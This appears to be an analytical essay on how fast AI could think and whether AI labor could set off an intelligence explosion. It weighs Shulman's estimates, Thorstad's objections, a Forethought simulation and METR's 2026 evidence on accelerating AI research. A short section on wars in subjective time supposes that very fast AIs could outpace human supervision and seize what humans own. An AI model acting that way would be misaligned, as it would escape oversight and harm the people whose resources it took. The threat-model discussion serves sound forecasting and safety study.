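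The combined output of all copies of a model is far larger, but it doesn't measure how fast any one copy could think. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that at the end of 2025 a large group of AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running a model similar to the Chinese Kimi K2.6. That would be enough for 5 million to 200 million copies at 100 tokens per second each.

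Even a single copy's speed can't be reliably expressed as a multiple of human speed, because nobody knows how many tokens per second a human thinks. A Hacker News commenter, joshjob42, reports that the AI 2027 scenario assumes humans think at about 15 tokens, or ten words, per second. By that estimate, a model producing 100 tokens per second is almost seven times as fast as a person. The same model is about 75 times as fast as someone typing 60 words a minute.

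The number of tokens a task requires matters just as much. Reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer, and Alderson notes that this takes up more and more of their time. The testing company Artificial Analysis therefore measures the wait for the first token of the answer as well as the output speed. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that this wait includes the time a model spends reasoning. The wait is closer than output speed to measuring how long a task takes, but it leaves out the time spent writing the rest of the answer and doesn't reflect whether the answer is any good.

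A real speed ratio compares how long a person and an AI take to finish the same work to the same standard. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to fix a program, while an AI spends ten minutes writing 60,000 tokens at 100 per second and then five minutes running tests. The AI's speed ratio is 2. If the model becomes ten times as fast, the writing takes one minute but the tests still take five, so the ratio rises only to 5. If the faster model is also less careful and has to do everything twice, the ratio drops to 2.5. Alderson similarly notes that when fast models were not clever enough, users had to redo the work and lost the time they had saved.

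### Wars and treaties in subjective time

The same difference in speed could make fast AIs hard for humans to oversee. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) reports a worry that an intelligence explosion would leave humans no time for extensive deliberation or supervision. While a government spends four weeks reviewing a proposal, AIs running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 77 subjective years to act.

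In the second interview with Patel, the same difference lies behind Shulman's example of wars that come once a year or even every nine hours for very fast minds. He also worries that AIs might seize what humans own in one of these conflicts, and that weapons humans would have taken centuries to invent could all arrive within a short period.

The figures depend on the causes of war speeding up along with thought. Quarrels and plans might speed up, but making weapons and moving armies would still take calendar time. It is therefore hard to imagine physical wars every nine hours, though they could plausibly happen every year.

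Shulman concludes that people should not go as fast as possible. He thinks spreading the change over a few years instead of a few months would be worth the delay of a year or two, because the change could be managed better. Greenblatt thinks humans could not keep up in fields with long chains of dependent steps unless they deliberately slowed the work down. The 2009 paper notes a standard objection, that regulation would fail because countries compete. People often cite the history of nuclear weapons to support this objection, and the paper examines how far that history applies to software.

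Shulman also concludes that people would have a strong reason to build very stable institutions. Societies tend to neglect dangers that are 50 or 100 years away. If the same dangers might arrive this year, a treaty that permanently bans wars with weapons of mass destruction becomes much more attractive. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar century contains 100,000 subjective years, so keeping the chance of such a war in that century to about 10% would require a treaty that fails only about once in a million subjective years.

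## How more labor would speed up AI progress

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so an intelligence explosion would require the supply of labor to grow faster than the difficulty, and a huge AI workforce would not be enough by itself. Shulman compares growth in labor with growth in difficulty using input-output curves, which relate growth in research effort to the resulting growth in performance. He told Patel that this was the core method he wanted to explain and that he thought it was underappreciated.

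### What the history of chips shows

His best data are about computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined how much research it took to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Shulman says that over the period they covered, the computing power that a dollar buys rose a million-fold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so

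20 doublings of output ÷ 4.2 doublings of input ≈ 4.8

The million is a round number. Patel quoted yearly growth rates from the same paper, 35% for transistor density and 7% for researchers. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, those rates compound to about 400,000-fold and 18-fold, or 4.4 doublings of transistor density for each doubling of researchers. Both the rounded figure and the compounded one give a ratio within Shulman's "four to five". He thinks the ratio has since fallen a little as Moore's law nears its end.

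People often cite the 18-fold rise in research effort as proof of diminishing returns. Shulman accepts that returns diminish, but points out that the extra computing power wasn't doing the research. If it had been, a million times the computing power would have supplied roughly a million times the labor, when the industry needed only 18 times as much. Each doubling of chip performance required about 16% more effort, but would have doubled the labor supply. The argument holds only while computing power can replace everything research needs, and he expects any input it can't replace to eventually become the bottleneck.

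### Why software would go first

Better AI software can run immediately on every GPU a company already has, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, and the first of those take months to arrive. Shulman therefore expects AI labor to go into software first, and into chips, factories and robots as the software gains run out.

The evidence on software is thinner. Shulman cites work by Tamay Besiroglu, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, which applies the same method to AI research. As he summarizes it, the number of people working on AI software doubles only every several years, while their improvements double effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) faster than that. He takes eight months as the time per doubling and supposes that each doubling makes the next one 25% to 35% more work. If AIs do all the research, the same doubling also gives them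 twice the labor:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (1.25 to 1.35) ÷ 2

Each doubling takes 0.63 to 0.68 times as long as the one before. The first takes eight months, the second a little over five, and the third a little over three. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, an endless series of doublings would take a finite time, 8 ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 21 months at the low end and 8 ÷ (1 − 0.675) ≈ 25 at the high end. Shulman didn't calculate this total, but it follows from his figures.

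The calculation assumes that progress keeps doubling forever, which is impossible. It also assumes that AIs do all of the research from the first day and that twice the labor gets it done in half the time. Shulman expects the process to slow down and stop when no better software is possible on the existing hardware, although he thinks it could go very far first. If chip technology had also stopped improving, he thinks mass production might still make computing about ten times cheaper before energy costs became the limit.

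Shulman also notes that some of what researchers measure as software progress comes from having more hardware, which lets them run more experiments and train larger models that get more out of each GPU. If the stock of chips stops growing, that part of the eight-month trend goes away.

### Where the loop starts

Shulman thinks the loop can start before AI reaches human level. He looks for the point at which AI contributes about as much to research as people do, which he puts at a 50% to 100% increase in researchers' productivity. A fax machine that makes office work 0.1% more productive doesn't change how fast Xerox invents things. But a 100% increase would cut the time for a software doubling from eight months to four. The better AI that results might then raise the increase to 200%, which would cut the time to under three months.

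An AI can contribute this much even while it is worse than people at many parts of the job, because it is cheap enough to do enormous amounts of the work it does well. Shulman expects software to be doubling every month or two by the time AI matches humans at everything.

The loop has to start while companies can still rapidly increase their spending on AI. In 2023 Shulman thought companies would probably raise spending on a single training run to $100 billion if the results stayed good. If the resulting AI still couldn't do enough research, progress would slow to the pace at which the economy and population grow, because companies can shift a large share of the world's money and scientists into AI only once. He therefore thought advanced AI was much more likely in the following ten years than in any later decade.

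Taken at face value, reports from researchers suggest that AI has already passed Shulman's starting point. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists two self-reported estimates of productivity gains: about twofold from a METR study and about fourfold from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (METR 2026). Both estimates come with strong caveats from their sources, and a researcher who feels twice as productive isn't necessarily making discoveries twice as fast.

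### Key researchers and scarce experiments

Patel made the related objection that an organization moves at the speed of its slowest part, so AI could not speed up OpenAI by 50% or more until it could do everything OpenAI's best researchers do. Shulman thought there was a lot of truth in this. Researchers at leading labs had told him that AI didn't help much with the work they knew best, but did help when they had to write code or look something up outside their specialty. That left them more time for the work only they could do.

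Under Amdahl's law, the work AI can't speed up limits the overall gain. If a researcher spends three quarters of the day on ideas and management, which AI can't help with, output rises by only a third even if AI does the rest instantly.

Anthropic's code output is some evidence against a rigid bottleneck. In 2026 the company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers had spent half their time on coding, and every piece of code had required a fixed amount of other work, they could not have more than doubled their output even if coding had come to take no time at all. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions the increase means individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. But some of the extra code may be worth very little. One person who responded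 to Kwa said AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before, as Patel's objection would predict.

Computing power for experiments is a harder limit, because it applies even when AI can do everything a researcher does. Forethought's report by Eth and Davidson examines a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips and finds two obstacles: the chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. The report's main answer is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips can run more of them. Past improvements had this effect, but researchers have usually used the freed computing power to train larger models, and the experiments that matter most may be the ones close to full size.

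A simple way to model this limit is to treat labor and experiments as equally important, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labor. Doubling labor would then cut Shulman's eight months to 5.7 instead of four, and reaching four months would take four times the labor. The 50% to 100% productivity gain he starts from would still speed up research, but much less than he suggests.

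### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same 18-fold figure to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler is left with the harder ones. He writes that even a small loss of research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

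Thorstad shows that ideas get harder to find, which Shulman already assumes, but in Shulman's loop the labor also compounds. If each doubling of software doubles the workforce and makes the next doubling 30% harder, the next doubling still takes less time. Progress would slow only if each doubling required more than twice the effort of the last, and Thorstad doesn't show that ideas get harder to find that quickly.

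Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to equating computing power with intelligence, but it applies less to Shulman's argument because he counts workers. If software needs half the computing power, twice as many copies can run on the same hardware, even if each copy is no smarter. But if the next discovery requires a smarter researcher, the extra copies may not help much, and Patel's objection applies again.

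Thorstad is more persuasive about how long such growth can last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Shulman considers the long growth of human civilization the closest analogy to his loop, since better technology supported more people, who then invented more technology. Population growth slowed largely because families chose to have fewer children, and a company with profitable AI workers has no similar reason to stop copying them. Still, the 1960 projection was completely wrong despite decades of good data, and Shulman has much less data on AI software.

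Thorstad's other reasons are that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits will slow it. Shulman agrees about the limits, but he and Thorstad disagree about how much can happen before AI reaches them.

### A model that includes the limits

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to answer that question with a simulation. It begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labor. The number of chips stays fixed, so only software improves. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

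| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Software doublings per doubling of research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace per doubling of parallel labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because experiments remain scarce and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. A simple formula that includes both effects gives about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. In interviews for AI 2027, for example, researchers thought that a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by only 40%. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because earlier AIs will already have made some of the easier discoveries.

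The second row of the table gives the input-output curve for software, measured as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. They started with a figure of 1.4 from image recognition and raised it to 4, because better software also makes AIs more capable. They then cut it to 1.2 to allow for fixed hardware and for ideas becoming harder to find. Shulman estimates that each software doubling requires 25% to 35% more effort than the last, which is equivalent to a figure between 2.3 and 3.1. That is inside their range but well above the median. At 1.2, each doubling requires 78% more effort than the last. With that figure in Shulman's loop, the endless series of doublings takes about six years instead of about two.

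In the simulation, the initial jump in the pace of software progress matters more than the feedback loop. With the median values, each software doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, so progress barely accelerates. But if software improves eight times as fast for a year, it makes eight years' worth of progress. Davidson and Houlden count that as four years of total AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power.

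They estimate a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years' worth of total progress within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. For the same progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They think progress thirty times as fast would require a major new paradigm.

The model assumes a fixed stock of chips, which makes these results too low because companies would keep buying more. But it leaves out any pause for safety or legal review, and its estimate of how far software is from its limits is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the specific numbers.

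### The evidence from 2026

AI companies' data now offer a partial test. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

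Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

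METR tried to separate the effect of AI labor from that of added computing power. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

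If the estimate is right, the gain in labor must be much larger than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Software is only one source of progress, so to double the total, software has to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times the labor. The work also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so Cotra arrives at roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported informally. She compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, a gain in speed rather than headcount.

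The implied increase in labor depends heavily on the overall acceleration. If software supplied half of earlier progress, an overall acceleration of 1.4 times implies about three times the labor, while 1.1 times implies only about 1.4 times the labor. Most of METR's range is therefore above Shulman's starting point, but the bottom is not.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, and nobody credited AI labor for that. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was about the same size, so it may be the same change in training methods arriving later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* confirms the earlier speed-up, with the best scores rising 90% faster from April 2024. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in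 late 2025. The dispute is about why the faster pace has continued, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

OpenAI's figures show a much sharper break but provide less evidence about its cause. They cover pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

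More computing power and better software both lower the loss, so we can't tell from the curve alone how much each contributed, let alone whether people or AIs improved the software. The LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to this account, when OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a surplus of computing power within a few months. That would produce a sharp break in the curve without any help from AI, although gw offers this only as a baseline for judging other explanations. Loss also leaves out part of what makes current models useful. Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.
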